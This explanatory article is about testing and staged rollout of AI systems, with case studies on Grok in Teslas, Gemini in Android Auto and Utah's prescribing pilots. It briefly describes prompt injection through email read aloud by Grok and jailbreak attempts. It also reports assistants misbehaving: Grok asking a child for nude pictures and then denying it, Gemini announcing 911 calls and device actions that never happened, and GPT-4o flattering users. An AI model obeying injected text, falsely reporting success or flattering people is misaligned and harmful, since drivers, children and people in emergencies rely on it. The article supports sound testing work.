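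A better test would count distinct closures. If Waymo's cars passed 3,000 different closures without entering one, and the closures were typical of those on its routes, the 95% upper limit would be 1 entry per 1,000 closures. Ten cars passing the same cones on one night would add little more evidence than one car would. Waymo can collect some of this evidence while California's ban lasts, because it can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. But each time a specialist takes over near a closure, someone has to work out whether the car would have entered it.

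### Applying the rule to a chatbot

A popular chatbot accumulates trials much faster than a robotaxi fleet. If it gives ten million replies in the day after a fix and none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures per ten million replies. But this limit holds only if someone checks every reply and the replies are independent.

Test prompts are often variations of one another. Suppose a company writes 100 test questions and rewords each of them 30 times, and the chatbot handles all 3,000 prompts correctly. The simple limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the results for rewordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (29 × 0.5), or 15.5. The 3,000 prompts therefore count as about 194 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1.5%.

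Correlation between tests can change how to interpret a perfect record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a record with some failures can allow confidence to keep growing towards certainty. This is probably because an unbroken run of successes could be due to correlation, while scattered failures are evidence that results vary from one test to the next.

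Some users also look for failures. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 comes from someone trying to defeat the chatbot's safeguards, and half of these attempts succeed. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 2,000. A service with ten million replies a day would produce 5,000 failures daily, yet a random sample of 3,000 prompts from real use would have about a 22% chance of containing none. If a publicised relaunch attracts ten times as many hostile users, daily failures will rise to about 50,000, even though the chatbot is the same.

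The company should therefore test hostile prompts as a separate subgroup with its own sample size, and have people who did not design the fix write them. If the chatbot withstands 300 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1% for attempts like those. That limit does not cover a different trick, which thousands of people can copy the same day a user posts it online.

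## What must be tested again when a chatbot moves into a car

A chatbot can pass thousands of test prompts on a website and still be largely untested for use in a car. It may talk to a driver who can't safely look at a screen, or to a child in the back seat. It may mishear a name over road noise, and later updates may let it place calls or spend money. Before the move, the company has to work out which earlier tests still apply and run new ones for everything else.

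### Grok's growing authority in Teslas

*Authority* is what a company allows a model to do on a surface, from answering questions to operating equipment. Grok had very little authority when it arrived in American Teslas in July 2025. Tessie's *Version 2025.26* (2025), a copy of Tesla's release notes, describes a beta version that "does not issue commands to your car". That limit did not restrict what Grok might say or who might hear it.

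By October 2025 Grok was also in Canadian Teslas. That month Farah Nasser, a former broadcaster in Toronto, told CBC News that during a conversation about soccer, the Grok in her Tesla had asked her 12-year-old to send nude pictures. According to MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025), the setting for adult content was off, but the children's mode was also off. The boy had picked a personality called "Gork".

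The evidence for this is fairly good, though incomplete. BroBible's *‘WARNING Parents’: Kids Debate Messi Vs. Ronaldo In A Tesla* reproduces a caption in which Nasser wrote that she was driving and did not record the first remark. She then filmed a second conversation, part of which Daily Hive transcribed. In it, Grok gave a crude sexual reason for having asked for a nude, then denied asking and joked that it might have meant a newt. The video supports Nasser's account, although chatbots often accept suggestions about what they said earlier. It also gives the child's age as 10. A log of the first conversation would show what Grok said, but Tesla tells owners that xAI processes the conversations and that Tesla cannot link them to a person or vehicle. Tesla may therefore be unable to look up what the assistant said in a car it sold.

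xAI could have corrected the instructions it blamed for the July posts and still missed this failure. To find it, testers would have needed long, ordinary conversations with children, using each personality and the settings a family would have if it changed nothing.

Tesla gave Grok its first control over the car in December 2025, when its Holiday Update let the chatbot add and edit destinations. In February 2026 Tesla brought Grok, with these navigation commands, to the UK and eight other European countries. Regulators in Britain and the EU were then investigating Grok over sexualised images of women and children, which Fortune (2026) had described in January. Grok still could not operate the seat heating, music or wipers, according to heise's *Tesla releases AI chatbot Grok for vehicles in Europe*. A wrong destination is usually a mild error, because it appears on the map and the driver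 can change it.

In the February release, Grok could also explain dashboard alerts using the owner's manual, according to The Independent's *Tesla rolls out Grok AI assistant to UK and Europe*. This feature could do more harm, because if Grok wrongly told a driver that a brake warning could wait, the driver might see nothing on the screen to contradict it. Tesla could test this by asking Grok about every alert in the manual, in every language it supports, and having engineers mark the answers. The same release offered children "Story Time" and a trivia game alongside adult modes called "Sexy" and "Unhinged", so Tesla also needed to test whether a child could switch from the children's features to the adult modes.

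Tesla presented these changes as features, and neither Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6* (2026), which reproduces the February notes, nor Tesla's Grok page mentions any tests. In April 2026, four months after Grok gained control of navigation, Tesla still told owners on that page that Grok issued no commands to the vehicle, so an outside reviewer relying on it would have assessed Grok as if it lacked that control.

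Drivers used to start a conversation by opening an app or holding down a button on the steering wheel. Tesla's spring update let them say "Hey Grok" instead, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with ‘Hey Grok’ and more*. Drivers no longer have to reach for a control, but a passenger can now wake the assistant too, and a voice on the radio might. The relevant measurements are how often the assistant wakes by mistake per hour of ordinary cabin noise and how often it fails to wake when the driver says the phrase.

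In July 2026 Tesla's summer update extended Grok's commands, reportedly to calls, music and climate control. Basenor's *Tesla 2026.26 Summer Update* (2026), a guide from an accessories shop, covers the new commands. Poultney (2026), in *Tesla's Summer Update makes Grok the smart assistant*, wrote that they make conversation with the car far more useful. That is a fair point, because a driver who can change the temperature by voice doesn't have to search for the control on a touchscreen.

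From September, subscribers to xAI's SuperGrok Heavy plan could also connect Grok to email, restaurant bookings and food delivery, The News International reported. Sending an email or buying a meal affects people and money outside the car, and the driver can't always reverse it. Email also brings text from strangers into the conversation. An attacker could send a message containing instructions for Grok, and the model might follow them when it reads the message aloud. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Testers would have to send such messages and count how often Grok follows the instructions.

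By October Tesla was offering this assistant in its robotaxis, including the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Tesla had not specified what passengers could do with the assistant or how it would handle unauthorised voice commands. Because strangers use a robotaxi one after another, a test also has to check that each passenger's accounts are signed out before the next gets in.

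| Date | What Grok could newly do | What needed testing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Talk | Conversations with children; effect on the driver's attention |
| December 2025 | Set destinations | Misheard place names |
| February 2026 | Talk to drivers in nine European countries, including about dashboard alerts | Other languages; dangerous advice about faults |
| Spring 2026 | Wake when someone says its name | False activations; missed requests |
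| Summer 2026 | Reportedly make calls and control music and climate | Wrong contacts; false reports of success |
| September 2026 | Use outside accounts | Identity, confirmation, cancellation and prompt injection |

### Spoken commands to the driving system

Grok's authority would increase most if it could direct Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. In June 2026 Musk said this was about three months away. ArenaEV reports that he was replying to a user who wanted to say things like "turn right here" or ask the car to drop people at an entrance and then park.

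Tesla had probably not released such spoken commands by late November. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* does not include them among the new features of FSD version 15. When a reviewer tapped a different parking space on the screen, nothing happened, and he had to drive manually, select the space and switch FSD back on. Tesla is unlikely to have finished the spoken version of a request that didn't yet work by touch, although it may have been running a limited trial.

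Unlike a coffee order, the command "turn right here" must be carried out almost at once. At 30 mph, a car travels about 90 feet in the two seconds an assistant might take to answer, so it may already have passed the turn. The driver may also have missed a cyclist. Tesla could reduce the danger by letting Grok only pass on requests, which the driving system could reject. Engineers would then have to show that the driving system rejects unsafe requests, including those that arrive late or that Grok has misheard.

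Tesla's published evidence for FSD itself would not help much. The company claimed a 25-fold reduction in critical interventions for version 15, but Nedelea points out that it gave no starting figure. Even a well-documented figure would describe a car choosing its own turns, with no passenger asking for different ones.

### Which evidence carries over

Results from tests of what a model says are the easiest to reuse. A model that refuses to praise Hitler in typed conversations will probably refuse in a car too, as long as the company uses the same model version, instructions and filters.

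| Evidence from a website or phone | Value in the car |
|---|---|
| Tests for hateful, sexual or dangerous content | High, if the model version, instructions and filters are identical |
| Accuracy on typed questions | Partial, because speech recognition adds errors of its own |
| Resistance to hostile prompts | Partial, because passengers, audio and connected accounts offer new ways in |
| Correct use of tools | High only for the same tools and permissions |
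| Users' ratings | Low, because a long answer that pleases a reader may distract a driver |

Website tests can't replace tests in the car for measuring how much the assistant distracts drivers, how well it recognizes their speech, whether it accurately reports what it has done, and whether it can call for help.

Small errors also add up between a spoken request and a completed action. Suppose an assistant recognises the right contact name 95% of the time at motorway speed, chooses the right action 99% of the time and completes it 99% of the time. If these errors are independent, it succeeds on about 93% of requests, while a company that had tested only the choice of action would expect 99%.

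How the driver learns about the other 7% matters as much as the percentage. Someone who asks for a calendar entry on a laptop can check the calendar, but a driver mostly has to rely on what the assistant says. A driver who hears "I couldn't reach Anna" can stop and try again, while one who hears "Message sent" when nothing was sent doesn't know that Anna is still waiting. Testers should therefore count false reports of success separately from ordinary failures.

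### What talking does to a driver

A driver can have both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road and still be distracted. In *Talking to Your Car Can Drive You to Distraction* (2016), Strayer, Cooper and colleagues at the University of Utah had 257 people use the voice systems of ten 2015 car models on real roads. The researchers measured mental workload partly by how quickly drivers responded to a small signal while driving and talking. On their scale, 1 was driving with no other task and 5 was driving while doing a demanding arithmetic and memory exercise.

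The voice systems averaged 3.34, with a range from 2.37 to 4.57. Complicated systems and long interactions scored worse, and older drivers had more trouble than younger ones. After participants took the cars home and practised for five days, tasks that had been hard on the first day were still fairly hard. Drivers also remained distracted for up to 27 seconds after the conversation ended, long enough for a car at 30 mph to travel almost a quarter of a mile.

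The wide range suggests that "voice control" is too broad a category to approve or reject at a deployment gate, since some designs demanded much less of drivers than others.

In a British simulator experiment, Ramnath, Kinnear and colleagues (2020, *Interacting with Android Auto and Apple CarPlay When Driving*) found that drivers' reaction times were about 30% longer when they used Android Auto by voice, and 53% longer when they used it by touch, than when they were just driving. Whether a new assistant improves safety therefore depends partly on what it replaces. A spoken request that saves a driver from typing an address probably helps, but a chat about history that the driver would otherwise not have had probably doesn't, at least in heavy traffic.

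On an empty road, a silent assistant may not be the safest. In *Driven to Discussion* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2018), 20 people each did two dull half-hour motorway drives in a simulator, in the early afternoon, when people tend to be sleepy. During one of the drives, a supposed digital assistant, actually operated by a researcher, talked to them. In that drive, they kept to their lane better, responded earlier to a potential hazard and felt more alert. The study was small, however, and the assistant never misheard anybody.

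All three experiments were done before Gemini or Grok reached cars. The voice systems in the first two could not hold long, open conversations as these chatbots can, and in the third a person played the assistant, so the percentages don't apply to the new assistants. A company could still use the same methods, having the same drivers perform the same tasks with the old assistant, the new one and the touchscreen, on busy and quiet roads. It should include requests that fail, because repeating a name four times is likely to take more attention than saying it once. Measuring for half a minute after each conversation would detect the lingering effect.

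US regulators have a partial model for testing whether an assistant distracts drivers. NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines recommend that no in-car task require a driver to look away from the road for more than two seconds at a time or 12 seconds in total. They apply to tasks done by eye and hand, so an assistant that talks for a minute and shows nothing on the screen would stay within both limits, however much it distracted the driver.

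### Gemini in Android Auto

Google faced a different problem from Tesla because it was replacing an assistant that drivers already used for calls and directions. *Gemini is here for Android Auto* (Kim, 2025) reports that Android Auto, which displays a phone's apps on a car's screen, was available in more than 250 million cars when Google announced Gemini's arrival there in November 2025. Gemini's predecessor, Google Assistant, worked from simpler commands.

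Google's help page *Make and receive phone calls* says that Gemini "will understand the same commands as Google Assistant". Google could easily turn this claim into a regression test by repeating drivers' most frequent requests with both assistants, on the same phones and cars, and comparing how many each completed.

The old assistant was a flawed benchmark. TechRadar's *Android Auto users complain about broken Google Assistant* describes drivers' complaints in March 2026 that it could no longer find nearby petrol stations or handle some calls. Some of the faults people later blamed on Gemini may therefore have come from Android Auto itself, but nobody outside Google can tell which without figures for both assistants.

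Complaints about Gemini grew as it reached more drivers. In May, Android Authority described a driver who asked for directions to a coffee shop and was told they were in the Atlantic Ocean. In mid-June, dozens of people found that Gemini could not place calls. They got an error message asking them to try again, and some fixed the problem by switching back to Google Assistant (McNeal, 2026, *Gemini call bug on Android Auto leaves drivers staring at error messages*). A day later, Google confirmed the fault and released a corrected version of the app (McNeal, 2026, *Google issues quick fix for broken Android Auto phone calls*). In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Google tells users to update but gives no cause.

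This failure was fairly safe because drivers could tell that the call had failed and had another assistant to use. Both protections weakened in September.

Gemini told some smartwatch owners that it had switched lights or air conditioning on or off when it had done nothing. Soon after Google said it had fixed this, some Android Auto users found that Gemini refused similar commands, saying it could not control smart-home devices "through Google Maps while driving" (Horne (2026), in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*). One user reported that the command had worked for months. Horne notes that nobody has established a link between the two faults. The refusal is better for a driver than a false confirmation, because the driver at least knows that the air conditioning is still off.

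The most serious complaint concerned emergency calls. A Reddit user wrote of trying twice in one week to report an accident through Gemini. Each time the assistant announced that it was calling 911, and then there was "No connection. No indication of failure". Several others in the thread described the same thing, according to AutoSpies' *Android Auto Update Fails At One Of The Most Basic Features* (2026), which summarises an article by the car site autoevolution. These first-hand accounts are unverified, and they can't show how often the fault occurred or whether it lay in Gemini, the phone or the network. They describe the same kind of failure as on the watches, a report of an action that had not happened.

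Drivers were also losing the old assistant as a backup. Owners of Motorola's folding Razr phones could not place calls through Android Auto while the phone was closed. Their workaround used Google Assistant and stopped working when Google removed it, according to The News International's *Android Auto's Razr calling bug just got worse with Gemini* (2026). Companies should therefore gate the removal of an old product separately from the launch of its replacement. Google could have kept Assistant available for calls and emergencies until Gemini handled both equally well.

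Google expanded Gemini again on October 20, bringing Personal Intelligence, which tailors Gemini's help to the individual user, to Android Auto and to cars with Google's software built in (Diaz, 2026, *Personal Intelligence hits the road*). By then, drivers had been complaining for about two weeks about another calling fault, in which the assistant kept asking whom to call however often they repeated the name. On November 5, Google's support specialists were still collecting details, and there was no confirmed cause or fix, according to *Android Auto’s endless calling loop is driving Pixel and Galaxy owners crazy* (Keverenge, 2026).

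Google could defend the expansion on the grounds that personalised answers may have nothing to do with the calling fault, and that a few dozen complaints among so many drivers may reflect a very low failure rate. It could check that rate by counting how many requests for a call led to one within, say, ten seconds, then compare the result with Google Assistant's and publish it. Without such a figure, outsiders are left with evidence like Horne's reader poll. Of 598 voters, 29% found Gemini too chatty and unreliable and 18% had gone back to the old assistant, together making up 58% of those who had tried Gemini in the car. People who read an article about Gemini's faults are more likely than most to have had trouble with it, so the poll is weak evidence about drivers in general.

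It does agree with other complaints about talkativeness. PhoneArena reported in August that drivers felt distracted and angry. *Android Auto's Gemini Switch Leaves Drivers Frustrated* (Hawkins, 2026) describes an assistant that keeps listing places after the driver has picked one and asks follow-up questions about places Hawkins visits often. In the Utah experiments, longer interactions imposed more workload, which suggests that habits that are annoying on a phone are a safety matter in a car.

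### Hazard analysis for a talking car

Car engineers have established methods for finding such problems before release. They start with ways people could get hurt and work back to what the equipment would have to do wrong.

*ISO 26262*, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers list each malfunction and the situations in which it could occur, and give every combination three ratings:

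- severity, from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones
- exposure, from E1 for situations most drivers meet less than once a year to E4 for those that arise on almost every drive
- controllability, from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could

The three ratings determine how rigorous the development and testing must be. Adding up their numbers reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For a total of 6 or less, ordinary quality control is enough.

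A chatbot can also do harm when every component works as designed, for example by mishearing a name on a noisy road. *ISO 21448* covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a design or from misuse that the maker could have foreseen. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as an open window or two people talking at once, and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about. Nasser's account fits here because a child could pick a personality that his parents hadn't checked without anything malfunctioning.

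Neither of those standards gives much detail on how to handle software that learned its behaviour from data. *ISO/PAS 8800*, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in vehicles. It covers setting safety requirements for the AI component, choosing data that represents the conditions of use, arguing that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring the component after release.

*UL 4600*, an American standard, requires a company to put all this evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company has to state what it claims, explain why its evidence supports the claim and deal with reasons to doubt it. The standard sets no pass mark, such as a maximum number of crashes per mile. It applies to vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision, which would include a Cybercab but not an ordinary car with Gemini on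 its screen, though its method works for either.

Android Auto has a further gap because ISO 26262 applies to systems installed in production vehicles, and Gemini runs on the driver's phone. Different companies make the car and the assistant, so each could reasonably think the analysis was the other's job.

### One hazard worked through

In an example from Reddit, a driver sees a serious crash and asks the assistant to call 911. The assistant says "Calling 911", but the phone never dials.

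An injured person could die while waiting for help, so the severity is S3. Most drivers need to make an emergency call less than once a year, so exposure is E1. Controllability depends on what the driver hears. If the assistant says the call failed, nearly everyone could dial by hand or ask someone else, which gives C1 and a total of 5, so ordinary quality control would be enough. If the assistant says it is calling and then goes silent, many drivers will wait, and some will drive on, believing help is coming. That is closer to C3, which brings the total to 7, or ASIL A.

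By this reckoning, the false announcement turns an ordinary software fault into a safety hazard. Engineers could dispute the ratings. The assistant didn't cause the crash, so they might rate only the harm from the delay, and a rating of S2 would bring the total back to 6. The exposure rating also doesn't account for the size of the fleet. If drivers made a million emergency calls a year through an assistant and one in 1,000 failed silently, 1,000 calls a year would not get through, even though almost no individual driver would ever encounter the fault.

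The next task is to find out how it could happen.

| Step | What could go wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the request | Noise, shock, an accent or a child's voice | Recorded and live speech in moving cars |
| Choosing the action | The model produces the words "Calling 911" without triggering the phone's dialler | Compare the model's words with its actual commands |
| Dialling | A locked or folded phone, a missing permission or a crashed app | Many phone models, with faults introduced on purpose |
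| Connecting | No signal | Cut the signal before and during the call |
| Reporting back | The assistant announces success too early | Compare each announcement with the state of the call |

The second row applies only to language models. In older assistants, the software that placed a call generally also announced it. A language model generates the announcement as text, and it can do so whether or not it has sent the command to place the call.

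The safest correction would be to take both placing emergency calls and reporting their status away from the model. A simple, separate program would listen for emergency requests and dial directly. The phone's record of the call would control what the driver hears, so the assistant could say "connected" only after someone had answered. If the call did not connect within ten seconds, the car would sound an alert, say that the call had failed and try again. This design is better than training the model to be more truthful about calls, because engineers can inspect the program and test every path through it.

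A chatbot that dials 911 whenever it hears the number will sometimes call when passengers are discussing the news, and false calls take up dispatchers' time. Asking "Do you want to call 911?" would prevent many of these calls but add a step for somebody who may be hurt or panicking. Testers need to measure both false calls and delays to real ones. One compromise is to start dialling at once and give the driver a few seconds to cancel.

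Test calls should go to a simulated dispatcher, since thousands of practice calls to a real emergency line would do harm. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent requests with no silent failure would put the silent failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. To keep the requests reasonably independent, the test has to vary the speakers, phones, roads and signal strength. It also has to include calls that cannot connect, which count as passes if the chatbot clearly reports the failure.

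The safety case could then rest on one main claim, that when a driver asks for emergency help, either the call goes through or the driver learns within ten seconds that it has failed. Each row of the table would become a supporting claim, backed by test results for the exact versions of the model, the app and the phone software. A reviewer could challenge any of these claims, for example because all the speakers in the tests were calm or because nobody tested a closed Razr.

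UL 4600 also calls for companies to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim after release. An obvious one here is the number of emergency requests not followed by a call within ten seconds. The logs need to record only the request, the time and the state of the call, so conversations would stay private. If the Reddit user's account is accurate, this measurement would have flagged the first failed call, and Google could have started investigating before the second.

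## How staged rollout limits and detects failures

Engineers can't think of every phone, accent and road before release, so some failures appear only in use. In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a system to a small share of users or places and widens the release only if the results meet conditions it set beforehand. This limits how many people a remaining fault can harm and gives the company a chance to find it early.

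### Setting up a stage

1. The company chooses the first group, such as one city or 1% of users picked at random.
2. It decides what to measure. The list should include the failure that caused the hold and any new harm the correction might do.
3. It writes a *stop rule*, a condition that halts or reverses the rollout. For Waymo, this could be a single car entering a closed lane.
4. It fixes the length of the stage, so that nobody can declare success on the first good day.
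5. It runs an older version alongside the new one, over the same weeks, and compares them.
6. When the stage ends, it widens the release, holds it or reverses it, according to the conditions it set.

The fifth step is awkward after a public failure because the obvious version to compare with is the one that failed. The company can instead compare with the last version that worked, or with the current one under an interim restriction.

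Comparing two versions also takes more uses than people expect. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 uses and the new one fails twice. With 10,000 uses of each, the company would expect 10 failures from the old version and 20 from the new one, and at the usual 5% significance level it would miss the difference more than half the time. With 50,000 uses of each, it would almost never miss the difference. But more data doesn't correct a bad measure. OpenAI compared its flattering GPT-4o update with the previous version, but judged them partly by users' ratings, which flattery can raise.

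### Four ways to keep a stage small

Limiting the number of users works well for a chatbot because the company can pick them at random. Even a small stage may cover many replies. If a service sends ten million replies a day, 1% of them is 100,000.

Driverless taxi services usually expand one area at a time. Waymo reopened freeway rides in Phoenix first. Its Phoenix failures in April 2026 involved signs at a closed ramp, while its Bay Area failures in May involved rows of cones, so a good month in Phoenix might have revealed little about how the cars handle cones.

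A company can also limit what an AI system is allowed to do. Grok in Tesla's cars could at first only talk, then set destinations, and later reportedly make calls. Tesla did not announce any results that Grok had to achieve before each step, and without such conditions this was a series of releases rather than a staged rollout.

The fourth limit is human review, which the company reduces as evidence builds up. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that Shanghai's October 2026 rules for testing automated vehicles start with one remote safety officer per vehicle and, with approval, let an officer watch up to three. Waymo's cars drove on California highways for years before the company offered public freeway rides there, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. A specialist at the wheel who takes over early prevents the harm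 but may also hide the failure.

It is best to loosen one limit at a time. If a company adds users and capabilities in the same week and failures rise, it can't easily tell which change caused the increase.

### The chance of seeing a failure

If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure happens on average once in 10,000 uses, a stage of 10,000 uses has a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The rule of three applies the same arithmetic to put an upper limit on the failure rate after a stage with no failures.

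But the company learns of a failure only if somebody notices and reports it. If this happens to a share r of failures, the chance of hearing about at least one is

1 − (1 − pr)^n

For the same failure, once in 10,000 uses, the chances are:

| Uses in the stage | Company hears of every failure | Hears of 1 in 10 | Hears of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
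| 30,000 | 95% | 26% | 3.0% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

In the last column, a stage of 30,000 uses would almost always end without a report, and the company would widen the release. On average, 100 failures would happen before the first report. If nobody can tell that the system has failed, r is zero and a stage of any size would end without a report.

An assistant that says it is calling 911 but never dials comes close to this. Logging every emergency request that isn't followed by a call could raise r from near zero to near one, which would help much more than making the first group ten times larger.

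Some harms also take longer to appear than a rollout stage lasts. The brain infection linked to the drug Tysabri was most likely in certain patients treated for more than two years, so a two-week trial would have missed it even with perfect reporting.

### Why volunteers can mislead

Companies often start with volunteers. OpenAI planned a volunteer trial phase after the GPT-4o failure, and Microsoft used preview releases for Recall, a Windows feature that takes snapshots of the screen. Volunteers are convenient because they expect faults and tend to report them. But they are also likely to be more skilled and patient than other users, and few are children.

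A higher failure rate and a lower reporting rate can cancel out, leaving the rate of reports unchanged. Imagine that a chatbot fails volunteers once in 20,000 uses and they report half the failures. The company receives one report per 40,000 uses. After the full release, members of the public ask vaguer questions, so the chatbot fails them once in 4,000 uses, but they report only a tenth of the failures. The company still receives one report per 40,000 uses, although the failure rate is five times higher.

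A volunteer stage can reveal obvious faults with few resources. The company then needs a stage with randomly chosen users before full release, and separate results for people the system is more likely to harm.

### CrowdStrike's 2024 outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. About 8.5 million of them crashed, many repeatedly, disrupting hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The update was a small file of rules for spotting attacks, and CrowdStrike had not released it in stages.

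CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. In CrowdStrike's tests and its first several releases of such files, the rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. A rule in the July 19 file used the 21st position, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

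The earlier releases worked well for real customers, but they were no evidence about this fault. In the detection formula, n counts only the uses in which the fault could have appeared, and n was zero until July 19.

A small first stage would very probably have caught the July 19 file, because the crash was obvious and came soon after the file arrived. In a summary that month, CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send each update first to a "canary" group, a small subset of computers. By August it had added successively wider groups. It waits after each step to gather data, and rolls back the update if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates.

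The old practice existed because these files are meant to counter new attacks quickly, and every hour an update spends in a canary group leaves other customers without the protection. For most updates, the delay from a short first stage would do little harm compared with the July 19 outage. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were online again.

### Error budgets as stop rules

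Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use an *error budget* to decide when to stop releases. They set a target for a service, and the budget is the shortfall that target permits. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* gives the example of a service with a 99.99% availability target, which has a budget of 0.01%, or about four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Developers may release new features while some budget remains. Once it is used up, they freeze all changes except urgent fixes until the service regains some budget or the month ends.

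Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* measures the budget over the preceding four weeks and exempts only security fixes and the most urgent problems from its release freeze. The exemption would matter after an AI failure too, because a company should stop adding users and powers but still be able to release the correction.

Agreeing on the rule in advance spares developers and safety staff an argument under pressure. However, Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards.

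A budget can also stop releases too late. In a worked example from Google Cloud, errors rise gradually and engineers raise the alarm after about seven days. They release fixes on day 16, but these don't work, and by then reversing two weeks of daily releases is impractical. The engineers stop releases only on day 20, when the service runs out of budget. An AI company in the same position could become unable to return to the old version, its best remedy, before its stop rule took effect. It should keep the old version ready to run for the whole stage.

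Budgets suit frequent, minor failures. A chatbot with ten million replies a day and a 99.99% target could give 1,000 bad replies daily without exceeding its budget. That may be tolerable if the replies give the wrong opening hours, but not if they advise taking a double dose of a painkiller. One severe failure should be enough to stop the rollout. Shanghai's rules, for example, require immediate suspension after specified serious crashes.

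### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
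- In the second stage, which has a limit of 500 patients, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
- After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

The pilot also limits the software's authority. The software can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier cases. At that rate, the physician would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, enough to show whether the disagreements are trivial. But if one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, the first 100 would have only a 9.5% chance of including one, and the first 500 a 39% chance. That may be acceptable for skin creams, but it would be a poor basis for moving on to heart drugs.

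These figures assume the physician catches every error, but someone who approves dozens of sound prescriptions in a row may stop reading closely. Nolla could measure this by slipping prescriptions with known errors into the queue and counting how many the physician rejects.

People have disagreed about such a design in an older Utah pilot, in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random. In the final stage, r is therefore at most 10% unless patients or pharmacists notice errors.

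In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. They wrote that the software had to show "consistent safety" before each step and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks, but they gave no figures for either. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported so far carried at most minor-to-moderate risk.

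The officials reply convincingly about the first stage but say much less about the last. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in designs like this one. The state could answer that objection by publishing the error rate at which each stage would end and the rate at which full review would return.

### China's approval rules for driving updates

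China requires carmakers to get approval before sending customers some driving updates. On February 25, 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a notice on over-the-air updates, which CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* summarises. A carmaker must file every update with the government. If an update changes the car's main technical parameters or concerns autonomous driving, the carmaker also needs a permit. A carmaker that uses an update to fix a defect must immediately stop making and selling the defective cars.

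The February notice preceded the fatal crash that news reports often link to these rules. ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) reports that a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on March 29, 2025, shortly after driving in an assisted mode, killing three people. On April 16 the ministry met nearly 60 industry representatives to clarify the rules. Carmakers could no longer test and improve driver assistance through updates to customers' cars without approval, according to a transcript that Reuters saw and Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* explains that officials had come to see frequent updates as hasty fixes for defective products.

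China has since added to the rules. A mandatory standard for vehicle software updates took effect on January 1, 2026, according to GII Korea's *Smart Car OTA Industry Report*. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance will follow on January 1, 2027, with requirements including data recording and user training. In October 2026 the government proposed that makers test innovative car designs through two winters and a summer before sale.

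A maker with a permit could apparently still update every car on the same day, because CMS describes no duty to release updates gradually. Approval can also delay fixes. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their driver assistance handled some extreme situations badly, and fixed the problem with an over-the-air update, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. A maker waiting for approval of such an update could switch the feature off in the meantime.

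### Exposing people to a system that has failed

A rollout stage after a public failure tests the correction on people. Li Fenggang, general manager of Beijing Hyundai, complained in 2026 that carmakers who skip tests turn consumers into "test drivers", according to Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars* (2026). That complaint is hard to answer when the maker could have found the fault on a test track. If the maker has run those tests and still isn't sure the correction works, it can defend the stage by pointing to consent, supervision and the ability to reverse the release.

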